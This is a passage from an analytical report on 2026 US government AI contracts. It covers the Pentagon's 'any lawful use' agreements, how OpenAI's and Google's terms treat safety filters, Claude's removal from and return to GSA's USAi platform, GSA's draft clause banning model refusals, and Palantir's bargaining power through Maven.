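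The passage offers weak protection. "Should not" is softer than the "shall not" in OpenAI's amendment, and its wording on human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as to weapons, which would make mass surveillance acceptable if a person supervised it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the passage "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

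Google's agreement differs from OpenAI's in what would happen after a model refuses a request. If Gemini declined to rank a list of buildings as targets and the Pentagon considered the request lawful, Google would have to help change the settings so that the request succeeds next time. OpenAI says it would decide for itself whether to change anything. Google may well be technically able to keep its filters in place, since it has described providing "API access" to its commercial models, which usually means that customers send requests to a service. But it has reportedly promised to use that control as the government asks.

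Google can still decide which projects to join. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported. But that withdrawal does not limit what the Pentagon can do with Gemini under the later agreement.

### The other companies

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gave the purpose as "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers secret data, and level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking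 Defense that some companies already had contracts and others were still working out the details.

*Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA as model suppliers, and AWS and Microsoft as infrastructure suppliers. Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, had not publicly released a model by July, according to Warren.

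| Company | Lawful use | Safety filters | Veto | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance and weapons | OpenAI says it has full discretion | No veto in the published clauses; OpenAI says it could terminate after a breach | Extracts and a heavily redacted amendment |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Must adjust them on request | None over lawful operational decisions | Passages quoted in the press |
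| SpaceX (xAI) | Lawful operational use | Unknown | Unknown | None for classified use |
| NVIDIA, Microsoft, AWS | Lawful operational use | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Reflection, Oracle | Lawful operational use | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms similar to Google's. This is probably right about lawful use, but it leaves out the apparent difference between OpenAI and Google over filters. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, so the contracts may not be identical.

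Warren asked Hegseth for the text of all eight contracts and an explanation of any differences between them. She wrote that the Pentagon had told Congress nothing about the contracts beyond the condition of lawful operational use. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed between February 28 and May 1, and whether the Pentagon had offered other companies anything it had not offered Anthropic.

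The documents that The Intercept obtained settle few of these questions. They include OpenAI's classified agreement, but the government redacted its entire "System Oversight" section. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but they are a different kind of contract, and The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' classified-network agreements in September. The missing section is therefore weak evidence that Google and xAI have fewer controls.

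Microsoft and AWS both sell OpenAI's models, and each now has its own agreement with the Pentagon. An analyst could therefore use the same GPT model under either OpenAI's contract or a cloud company's, and the restrictions might differ. Anyone who holds the weights of NVIDIA's open-weight models can run them without NVIDIA's filters.

### If the safety stack blocks a lawful use

Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if OpenAI's safety stack blocked something that the "all lawful purposes" clause allows. OpenAI says it keeps full control over the safety stack, will not deploy its models without guardrails, and could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it.

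Under the published extracts, the Pentagon may use the system for lawful purposes consistent with "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could claim that its safety stack is one of those protocols. The Pentagon could reply that the phrase means its own protocols, and that an urgent mission is an operational requirement. The extracts do not settle which reading is correct, though the redacted section on oversight might.

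In March, Tillipman could not tell what type of contract OpenAI had signed. The released documents suggest it is an amendment to the 2025 prototype agreement, which was an "other transaction". If so, disagreements about a blocked request are resolved by whatever procedure the two sides negotiated, which is also secret.

The technical control would prevail at first, because an analyst's request fails if OpenAI's classifier blocks it, regardless of legal opinion. This is an advantage over a usage policy, but it would last only as long as OpenAI was willing to resist pressure to change the classifier.

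There are good reasons to expect such pressure. In a January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models without usage policies that limit lawful military work, and Tillipman thinks this covers technical guardrails as well as contract terms. Altman told employees that good models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests he expected the government to tolerate the controls because the models were good, not because the contract required it to. He also predicted that a competitor, probably xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." This was a rival's guess, but it shows that OpenAI knew its position depended on what its competitors offered.

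Those alternatives are now available in Maven. If ChatGPT refuses a lawful request, an analyst may be able to send it to Grok instead. OpenAI would then have kept its own model out of the operation without preventing it. The Pentagon might even tolerate OpenAI's controls because a blocked request would matter little when another approved model can do the same task.

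## Civilian government platforms: USAi and services abroad

The presidential order of February 27, 2026 also took Claude away from civilian agencies, most of which had no part in the dispute over weapons and surveillance. The General Services Administration (GSA) removed Anthropic's models from USAi, a platform it runs for other agencies, the same day and restored them five weeks later. During those five weeks, GSA published a draft contract clause that would have given civilian agencies much the same rights over AI models that the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic.

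### How USAi works

GSA launched USAi in August 2025, promising agencies a free platform for experimenting with AI models and adopting them. The first models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and an official told FedScoop that GSA would be a "curator of sorts", deciding which models to offer. An agency could try several models without buying and authorizing each one separately (Nextgov/FCW, *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi*, 2026).

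USAi has a chat assistant, a programming interface (API) for agencies' own software, and a console where managers can track use and compare models. GSA's *Accelerating trusted SI adoption across government* describes all three. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", GSA's current name for AI. The platform has a moderate security rating under the federal information security law, and users may not enter classified information.

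In November 2026, GSA's *API Documentation* listed 27 language models: ten each from Anthropic and OpenAI, three each from Google and xAI, and one from Meta. Some agencies have access to fewer. All the models take requests in one format, which GSA based on OpenAI's, so a programmer can switch from one company's model to another's by changing the model's identifier, as with Bedrock's Converse format.

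GSA warns that models may respond differently to the same request, and it advises agencies to keep a set of representative tests and rerun them whenever they switch models. One basic difference is that Claude Sonnet can read a PDF that contains only scanned images, but Llama cannot. The shared format also cannot yet make any model follow a fixed output layout.

Switching models can change the safety controls too. USAi gets its models through Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds. The OpenAI and xAI models come with a Microsoft filter that screens for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. GSA provides no filter for Claude, Gemini or Llama beyond the developers' own safeguards.

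Suppose an office that helps victims of violent crime uses a GPT model to summarize 1,000 witness statements, and the filter blocks 30 of them. If the office switches to Claude, those 30 statements may go through, but the office loses a check on everything else the model reads and writes. GSA makes agencies that use the API fully responsible for adding their own safeguards. For the chat assistant, GSA supplies guardrails and standing instructions, including one to quickly steer users away from polarizing topics.

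### Who uses it and whose rules apply

Fifteen agencies used USAi in April 2026. By June 11, more than 25 did, and GSA planned to add another 60 by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk (2026). The free period ended in September, when GSA announced a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", as FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* reported. In October, GSA's *Partnerships* still listed no rates. Paying for usage gives agencies more reason to compare models on price, but the new fee could discourage some from joining.

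GSA's own rules for users, the November 2025 version of its *Rules of Behavior*, prohibit illegal activity, malware, hateful or sexually explicit content, and attempts to get around the safety filters. They do not mention surveillance, weapons, or the developers' usage policies. Those policies may still bind GSA or its cloud suppliers, but an employee who read only GSA's rules would not learn about them.

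Model developers can do little to check how people use USAi. GSA's *Privacy Policy*, written for the free trial, promises that developers cannot see prompts, responses or uploaded documents. Each agency's administrators can read its logs for a limited time before USAi deletes them. Anthropic therefore had about as little ability to detect a breach of its own policy on USAi as it had on the Pentagon's networks.

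### The removal of Claude

On February 27, GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule, the government's main purchasing catalog, with more than $52.5 billion in sales in fiscal 2025. It also ended Anthropic's OneGov agreement, a government-wide discount deal, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The agreement had let agencies get Claude for $1 a year.

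Few agencies used USAi at the time, so most of the work of removing Claude took place in departments' own systems. The table draws on agencies' statements and internal messages from the first days after the order. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* collects many of them.

| Agency | Use of Claude | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | Moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and began testing Grok |
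| State | StateChat, an internal chatbot with thousands of users | Switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Department-wide access | Disabled it and sent staff to ChatGPT and Gemini |
| Office of Personnel Management | Summaries and drafting, in a trial | Stopped the same day and expected no effect on its work |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned | Began a review and promised to meet the six-month deadline |

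Treasury's spokesman said the move had "proceeded easily". That is plausible for coding assistants, because an engineer can try a new one on the next task and usually see right away whether its code runs. But the spokesman was defending a decision by the department's secretary, and gave no figures on the engineers' output.

The State Department's experience was more mixed. A source told FedScoop that the order vindicated the department's choice to build StateChat, which uses Palantir's software, on several models. The switch was fast, but according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), the replacement's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. A diplomat who asked about a government that took office in early 2025 might have received an outdated answer. Staff who had built custom assistants on Claude had until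 March 6, one week after the order, to move them to another approved model.

Some of the harder work, replacing Claude in systems that depended on it, never started. HHS turned off its employees' direct access to Claude, but told technology chiefs in its divisions to work only on identifying which other systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace it, "not on implementing changes now". It was unclear whether NASA had another model for its two chatbots. The speed of the civilian removal is therefore a better measure of how quickly agencies could turn Claude off than of how quickly they could replace it.

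Agencies also had trouble tracking where they used Claude. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, but considered this almost certainly an undercount. Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, despite its 100 engineers. The cybersecurity center at the Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude through a product from Andesite AI, which accessed the model through Amazon Bedrock.

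Many civilian agencies cut off Claude within about a week, while the military took about seven months. This was mainly because civilian staff used Claude for chat, drafting and coding, which other available models could also do, while the military had built it into workflows on classified networks where no substitute was approved.

### The return of Claude

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked the order on March 26. On April 3, GSA (2026) withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic to USAi and the purchasing catalog, 35 days after removing the company. *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026) reports that federal workers who had lost access to Claude for Government, Anthropic's own service for agencies, also heard that they could log in again.

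In its final ruling on August 27, the court held that GSA and seven other civilian agencies had broken the law by ordering an end to the use of Anthropic's products. The government had argued that the agencies were doing "internal IT housekeeping" and choosing among optional AI models. This defense depends on the models being interchangeable, so that removing Claude from a menu of several is a routine decision.

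Judge Lin rejected the argument because the agencies had announced that they were carrying out the president's order, which she found was unlawful retaliation. Anthropic also lost customers because of their decisions. However, she ruled against Anthropic on this claim for five other agencies, including HHS and NASA, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. Under her ruling, an agency may still drop a model because it is expensive or performs badly, but it may not do so to punish the developer for criticizing the government.

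GSA did not remove Claude again after the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in September. On November 25, GSA's *Buy SI* offered agencies and state, local and tribal governments a 40% discount on Claude until January 2029. OpenAI's discount was 50%, until December 2028. Federal agencies could get Google's and xAI's products for less than a dollar per agency until early 2027.

These lists show that agencies can buy and use Claude again, but not that the agencies that left have returned. An agency that had rewritten its prompts for GPT would have to redo some of that work to switch back, and it might hesitate to depend on Claude while the litigation continued. By then, at least one contractor, which had a contract with Anthropic worth several million dollars a year, had made a costly switch to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

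### The draft clause for civilian contracts

GSA published its draft clause on March 6, a week after the order. Tillipman describes it as extending the Pentagon's "any lawful use" requirement to civilian purchases. The clause would have applied to GSA contracts for AI, including those under the Multiple Award Schedule.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system during the contract "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the clause, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause prevails over any conflicting commercial terms from the supplier.

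Commercial purchases usually start from the supplier's own terms, and this would have reversed that. Tillipman explained in Washington Technology that the government can ask for broader rights than other customers get, but the supplier has to agree and may want to be paid for them.

The draft also covers developers that have no contract with GSA. It calls the company that signs with GSA the "Contractor". Anyone else who directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the AI system is a "Service Provider", even if they are not a subcontractor. The Contractor is responsible for making sure the Service Provider follows the clause. If a developer sells only through a reseller and its model does not comply, the reseller, not the developer, would be in breach. The reseller would then face the same choice as an integrator under the Pentagon's clause.

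Suppose a reseller supplies an immigration agency with a model whose developer forbids using it to predict criminal behavior from social media posts. The agency asks the model to score 2,000 visa holders on their likelihood of committing a crime, and its lawyers consider the request lawful. Under the draft, the developer's written ban would not bind the agency. If the developer also ran a filter that blocked the request, the reseller would be in breach until someone removed the filter.

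It is less clear what would happen if the model itself refused because of its training. The ban on refusals covers the whole AI system, but GSA added that the ban does not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. The most natural reading is that a supplier would have to remove its filters but could leave trained behavior alone. If so, developers that rely on training would keep more control than those that rely on separate filters, such as OpenAI with its safety stack.

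Another paragraph would have made misuse harder to detect. It would have allowed people to review government data only where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and suppliers would have had to record each review in a log visible to the government. This would have protected agencies' confidential information, but a developer probably could not have had its staff read conversations only to check whether an agency was following the developer's policy.

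GSA let the parties to an individual order agree to revise several paragraphs, including the one with the license and the ban on refusals. An agency that badly wanted a particular model could therefore have accepted its developer's restrictions.

Other parts of the draft would have made models easier to replace. Suppliers would have to use open data formats and standard programming interfaces, and let agencies export their conversations, documents and knowledge bases in a form that another system could read. They would also have to make a reasonable effort to keep the old version running for at least 30 days alongside a new major version. If a system chose among several models automatically, it would have to record which one it used and why. These rules deal mostly with connection and data, though the overlap period would also help with testing, but only for planned upgrades. The draft would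 not have given the State Department more than the week it had to move its customized assistants.

### Industry's objections and the second draft

Suppliers objected to the draft's broad scope, its unlimited license and its ban on foreign AI components, which covered even open-source data and research, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, noted that contracts in GSA's catalog normally include suppliers' standard commercial terms, but that the draft did not mention them. This was a strong objection, since the point of buying commercial products is to get them on roughly the terms that other customers accept.

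GSA first responded by extending the comment period to April 3 and leaving the clause out of the next update to its catalog contracts. On June 17 it published a second draft, limited to contracts in which a large language model processes government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that GSA pulled back from the sweeping "any lawful Government purpose" license. The new draft also replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for models from US companies, and required GSA to give contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before terminating a contract for cause.

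These concessions helped the companies that sell to GSA but did not remove the burden on developers further up the supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that the second draft's requirements must flow down through the whole chain, including to developers and integrators that are not party to the main contract. In the first draft, GSA had made the Contractor answerable for such companies.

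PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but called the flow-down obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models. The objection is persuasive because a developer that has published its weights may have no contract with a company that uses them, and may not know the company exists, so the company would have no way to pass the terms on to the developer. If GSA enforced the requirement strictly, contractors might have to give up open-weight models, which would leave agencies with fewer substitutes.

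The clause was still a proposal when comments closed on August 3. GSA said in the notice accompanying the second draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that it wanted feedback before deciding on further action, such as a formal rulemaking.

### Beyond defense and beyond one administration

The civilian cases make it unlikely that the pattern depends on defense work. Civil servants who used Claude to summarize documents lost it because of a disagreement about weapons and surveillance, and GSA then proposed "any lawful" terms for contracts that mostly concern office work. But a single administration issued the Pentagon's memo, the order against Anthropic and the first draft of GSA's clause within two months, so these events are poor evidence of what a different government would do.

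Other governments, including those of the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore, provide AI tools to their officials. Neither the president's order nor GSA's clause applies to them. A foreign ministry that used Claude through an American cloud company could presumably have kept using it in March 2026. Its access would still depend on American suppliers and their terms, which it might find harder to change because it has less buying power than the US government. The American record doesn't show whether these governments designed their services to make models replaceable, how quickly they could replace one, or whose usage terms bind their officials.

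## Palantir after the change of models

The Pentagon removed Claude from Maven but kept Maven itself, and the software's use grew while the model behind it was changing. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, Mazol told a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Palantir, which owns Maven, is much harder to replace than any developer whose models it offers. It could use the resulting bargaining power to limit what the military does with AI, but its chief executive, Alex Karp, thinks the Pentagon should have wide freedom to use the technology.

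### What Palantir's software holds

Palantir builds its software around an "ontology", a shared description of the things an organization works with and what its staff can do with them. Customers create it by mapping their existing data to objects, properties and links, according to Palantir's *Ontology building*. Palantir's *The Ontology system* describes three other parts: logic, which can be a simple rule or a call to a language model; actions, which change records in other systems; and security rules, which determine who may do what.

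In an invented example, a navy tracks its supply ships in three databases, one each for positions, cargo and repairs. The ontology represents each ship as one object with a location, a cargo list and a repair history, and links it to the base waiting for the cargo. An action called "reroute" changes the ship's destination and notifies the base. Logistics officers may use this action, while analysts may only view the ship's data. A language model can answer questions such as "Which ships will arrive late?" and draft the message to the base.

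If the navy replaces the model, the answers may differ, and someone has to test the prompts again. The ships, links, permissions and reroute action stay the same. If the navy replaces the platform, it has to connect the three databases to a new system, define the objects again, rebuild the action and decide again who may use it. It probably has to retest the prompts too.

Palantir's *Object permissioning* distinguishes access to the definition of an object type, such as "Airplane", from access to the records of particular planes. Customers can also restrict individual rows or columns of data, and an AI agent can inherit its user's permissions.

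The platform also records who took an action, what it was, when it happened and which resources it involved, according to Palantir's *Audit logs*. Customers can copy new logs to their own security systems within about 15 minutes, so they can keep this history if they leave Palantir. The copies would help an investigator but would not be enough to get another platform working.

Maven is a much larger version of the ship example. US Central Command's installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A user can select a target that software has detected, compare nearby aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff previously needed eight or nine systems for this and moved detections between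 them by hand.

Language models do only some of this work. Other AI models find vehicles and buildings in video, and a Palantir document reviewed by CSIS lists generative AI as one of six basic capabilities. Still, an anonymous official estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Without a language model, Maven would therefore be much less useful, but several companies can now supply one.

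### How users choose a model

The people who build an application usually choose its model, so an analyst who uses the finished application may not be able to choose it. Palantir's *Model Catalog* describes a tool that lets builders browse the available models, try them, and compare two of them on the same task. Builders see only the models their administrators have enabled.

Every model starts as "experimental", which means its interface may change and its capacity may be limited. Palantir promotes it to "stable" once it meets the company's standards for performance and availability. When the developer plans to retire a model, Palantir marks it as "sunset" and later removes it. Any project that still depends on it has to move to another model.

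Government customers may have fewer practical choices than the number of models on Palantir's list suggests. In November 2026, Palantir offered them Grok 4.6 and two Gemini 4 models for unclassified work, but marked all three as experimental. A cautious agency might not want to move an important workflow to a model with that label.

Programmers can also send requests in Anthropic's, OpenAI's, xAI's or Google's own format to an address run by Palantir, which limits the rate of requests, applies its rules on data and records usage. As on Bedrock, this makes existing software easier to move, but it keeps Palantir between the model's developer and the user. Customers who want a model that Palantir does not supply can connect their own.

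Maven's users had no such choice before the dispute, when Claude was the only model on the classified networks. Palantir could fairly call its software model-agnostic, but Maven, its best-known military product, depended on one developer. On March 12, 2026, Karp said that Palantir's products would "probably be integrated with other large language models," according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

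By October, Sankar was listing xAI, OpenAI, Google and open-weight models as the Pentagon's options, Stan reported. The dispute forced Palantir to do costly work but left it less dependent on any one developer.

### Contracts after the dispute

On March 9, 2026, ten days after Trump's order against Anthropic, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote a memo to make Maven a program of record, a formally approved purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Commanders can rely on such a program for years instead of finding money for it each time. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes Feinberg as writing that the change would provide "the stable funding and resourcing necessary" to develop Maven. He wanted it made by the end of the fiscal year on September 30. On September 22, Harper still described the change as ordered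 rather than finished.

Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) attributed the decision to the fallout with Anthropic. The timing fits, but Feinberg's reasons concerned a much older plan to connect the military's sensors, commanders and weapons. Maven had also been growing for years, and the Pentagon might well have made the same decision if Anthropic had accepted its terms.

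Palantir's largest contract ceilings also predate the dispute. A ceiling is the most the government may order, and actual spending can be much lower. The Pentagon signed a five-year Maven contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2025). A year later it raised the ceiling by $795 million, to $1.275 billion, for a contract that ends in May 2029, according to the official notice reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *US Army awards $795M Mod to Palantir contract*. In August 2025, the Army combined 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The following month, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2025) announced a license giving all Marines access to Maven.

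Palantir kept winning work from the Pentagon and elsewhere while the Pentagon was removing Claude. In April 2026, it signed a $300 million purchase agreement with the Department of Agriculture, GovCon Wire reported. In September, the Army ordered eight TITAN intelligence systems from Palantir and Anduril for a combined $192 million (Lawrence, 2026, *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). The Army also awarded Palantir a contract that month for software to manage ammunition (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*).

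*Swappable*, an article in the newsletter divergentcompute, adds up the money federal agencies committed to Palantir. The total for January to March 2026 was $629.7 million, about three times the total a year earlier. But the previous quarter's total, from before the government acted against Anthropic, was already up 255% from a year earlier. The figures are therefore good evidence that losing Claude did not quickly hurt Palantir's government business, but they provide no evidence that the dispute increased it.

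A later decision suggests that the Pentagon is closely attached to Palantir. On August 4, Feinberg told officials to provide up to $244 million for the company's services through March 2027 and to look for more money to cover the period until the end of 2028, according to a draft memo described in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026). Feinberg credited Palantir with helping to find delays in munitions production but did not specify which programs would get the money.

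The memo's subject line was "Funding Palantir", and it cited none of the legal grounds for skipping a competition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition*. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, reports that Feinberg ordered agencies to find uses for the software. Pentagon officials left many questions about it unanswered that week, according to Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*. A buyer normally identifies a need and then looks for a supplier. Feinberg may have started with the supplier because he considered Palantir irreplaceable, or simply because he liked its work.

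At least one part of the Pentagon was willing to go without Palantir's software. The Defense Intelligence Agency was building its own data analysis system, MARS, instead of buying a commercial one, and Axios reported that it had been developing MARS for eight years. In May 2026 Palantir formally protested against the agency, arguing that it was wasting money and breaking the law by refusing to consider commercial products.

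### An illustrative calculation of bargaining power

A supplier's threat to leave is worth roughly the one-off cost of replacing the supplier plus the monthly losses until the replacement works. The numbers in this example are invented, not estimates for Maven.

Suppose a military command gets $20 million of benefit a month from a platform, and half of that depends on a language model. Several equally good models are already approved. If the current model's developer leaves, the command spends $6 million on rewriting prompts and retesting, and loses $2 million a month for the two months this takes. The developer's threat to leave is therefore worth $10 million.

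No other platform is ready to take over. If the platform owner leaves, the command spends $150 million on new data connections, permissions and workflows, and loses the full $20 million a month for two years. The owner's threat to leave is therefore worth $630 million, or 63 times as much.

If the best substitute is worse than the original model, the command will be worse off even after the switch is complete, until a competitor matches the original.

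| Who leaves | One-off cost | Loss during the switch | Loss from lower quality afterwards | Value of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, equal substitutes approved | $6m | $2m × 2 months | None | $10m |
| Developer with a small, short lead | $6m | $2m × 2 months | $1m × 3 months | $13m |
| Developer with a large lead for a year | $6m | $2m × 2 months | $5m × 12 months | $70m |
| Developer, no substitute approved | $6m | $10m × 6 months | None | $66m |
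| Platform owner, no substitute | $150m | $20m × 24 months | None | $630m |

The fourth row resembles the Pentagon's position in February 2026, when Claude was the only model on its classified networks. Approving other models reduces the value of the developer's threat from $66 million to $10 million, even though the models are no easier to exchange. The approvals of 2026 therefore probably weakened developers more than any shared request format did.

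A developer can regain that leverage by training a much better model. If its lead is worth $8 million a month, the lead must last seven months for the threat to be worth $66 million again. If competitors catch up in two months, as Michael predicted they would with Mythos, the threat is worth only $26 million. The NSA's permission to keep using Mythos shows that a lead in one important skill can outweigh even a public ban. But to match the platform owner in this example, the developer would need a lead worth the model's entire $10 million a month for more than five years.

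These totals measure what the government would lose if Palantir left, but a threat to leave is useful only if the government believes it. Palantir would also lose a great deal, since its US government revenue was $687 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to divergentcompute. The government can also make it hard to leave. Suppliers usually have to keep working during a contract dispute, and Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to keep Claude. Palantir is therefore more likely to use its position to negotiate prices and renewals than to threaten to switch Maven off.

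### Who sets the limits on use

A platform owner with this much bargaining power could set its own limits on how the government uses AI. It could also pass on the terms the government wants, even if it is strong enough to set its own.

Palantir has better technical means of limiting how models are used than Anthropic had. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp told Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*. Palantir's software also holds information that a model may never see, such as who is asking, which agency that person works for and where a record came from. If a database marks which phone records belong to Americans, the platform could keep those records away from the model or require a lawyer's approval first. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would have been much easier to enforce in Palantir's platform than in Claude.

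Karp told Mathews that he was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and that technology companies should form a consortium and impose the limits on themselves. But he supports "wide license" for the Pentagon, arguing that China, Russia and Iran will build military AI tools whatever American companies do. He said he would favor very heavy legal constraints if he knew that those countries would not build them.

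The argument about adversaries supports the United States having military AI, but it does not explain why the Pentagon needed permission for every lawful use. A Chinese autonomous weapon may be a reason to want a similar one, but it is hardly a reason to monitor Americans. Karp addressed surveillance separately, saying that the Pentagon had no plans to use these products domestically and that its terms were about foreigners in wartime. If that is right, keeping Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance would have restricted the Pentagon very little. But Karp was describing the plans he knew of in March, and his assurance does not bind the Pentagon.

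Foreign and domestic use may become harder to separate as Maven spreads. Mazol said in September that the Pentagon was extending it to the National Guard Bureau, and the National Guard also works inside the United States, for example after natural disasters. A rule based on whose data the software uses is therefore more reliable than one based on which department is the customer, though the expansion is not evidence of surveillance.

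Palantir has a Privacy and Civil Liberties team of engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. The team builds protective features into the products and helped set up ways for employees to report work they consider unethical, including a hotline. Critics, including some Palantir employees, object to the company's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Employees can object through the hotline, but managers still decide whether to refuse the customer. Likewise, features such as permissions and logs limit only what the customer or Palantir decides to limit.

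Karp's statements about military work best fit a company that could set limits but does not want to. In practice this is hard to distinguish from passing on the government's terms, since the analyst works under the same rules either way. Hegseth's January memo also requires "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's AI contracts, so Palantir might have had to accept it even if Karp had disagreed. The difference would matter if Palantir's management changed its mind. If the company already has the power to set limits, it could start using that power without changing the software. Otherwise, it could do little.

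Karp says he wants companies to set limits on domestic work, so the better test is what Palantir does when a civilian agency's lawful request crosses one. His proposed consortium makes sense commercially, because a company that sets limits on its own may lose customers to a competitor. But it would also let a group of companies, rather than Congress, decide what federal agencies may do, an arrangement Karp rejects for the Pentagon.

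Palantir's role in the dispute over the capture of Maduro suggests that a developer should not expect an integrator to take its side. Michael alleged that Palantir had told the Pentagon that Anthropic was asking whether the military had used its models in the operation. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with Palantir beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Whichever account is right, Palantir did much more business with the Pentagon than with Anthropic, so defending Anthropic's restrictions would have been a considerable risk.

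### The case against depending on Palantir

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) argues that the Anthropic dispute was a small part of the government's larger dependence on private companies for military technology, with AI as the latest example. Toh and Mullins write that by the end of the 1970s the government had begun to give up its own capacity to develop and maintain this technology because it expected competition to make innovation faster and cheaper. But defense companies merged after the Cold War, and costs did not fall.

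Maven is central to their case. Taxpayers helped fund its development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies. They argue that a military that rents its software has limited ability to control and oversee the models and data behind life-and-death decisions. They want the government to rebuild its capacity to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI systems, starting with the data. They would still let it buy commercial technology, and they accept that the change would be expensive and inefficient at first.

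The point about ownership is persuasive, because the Pentagon could replace Claude without Anthropic's cooperation but would find it much harder to replace Maven without Palantir's. The claim that the military was still struggling to remove Claude in October 2026 is less convincing, since the reports cited for it date from March. The Pentagon said in October that it had finished removing Claude, although the quality of the replacements remains uncertain.

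Ownership and oversight are also separate problems. The Pentagon could own all of Maven's code and still use it badly, and a rented system can keep thorough logs that inspectors are free to read. Buying out Palantir would not have given the Pentagon a framework to guide its wider project of connecting sensors and weapons, of which Maven is now a core part. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no such framework.

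The dependence dates back to at least 2023, when the Pentagon published a notice naming Palantir as the only suitable supplier for a $13 million Maven contract, according to *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023). As with Africa Command's case for buying from Microsoft, officials had a reason to play down the alternatives. But each contract awarded this way adds data and trained users to the platform, which makes it more accurate to call Palantir the only suitable supplier the next time.

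### Competition and contract terms as remedies

A defender of the current system can reply that Palantir has competitors. In March 2026 the U.S. Army gave Anduril its own enterprise contract, which replaced more than 120 separate purchases (U.S. Army, 2026). Smaller companies also benefited from Anthropic's removal. In *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026), Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI both reported a surge of interest from the military and investors.

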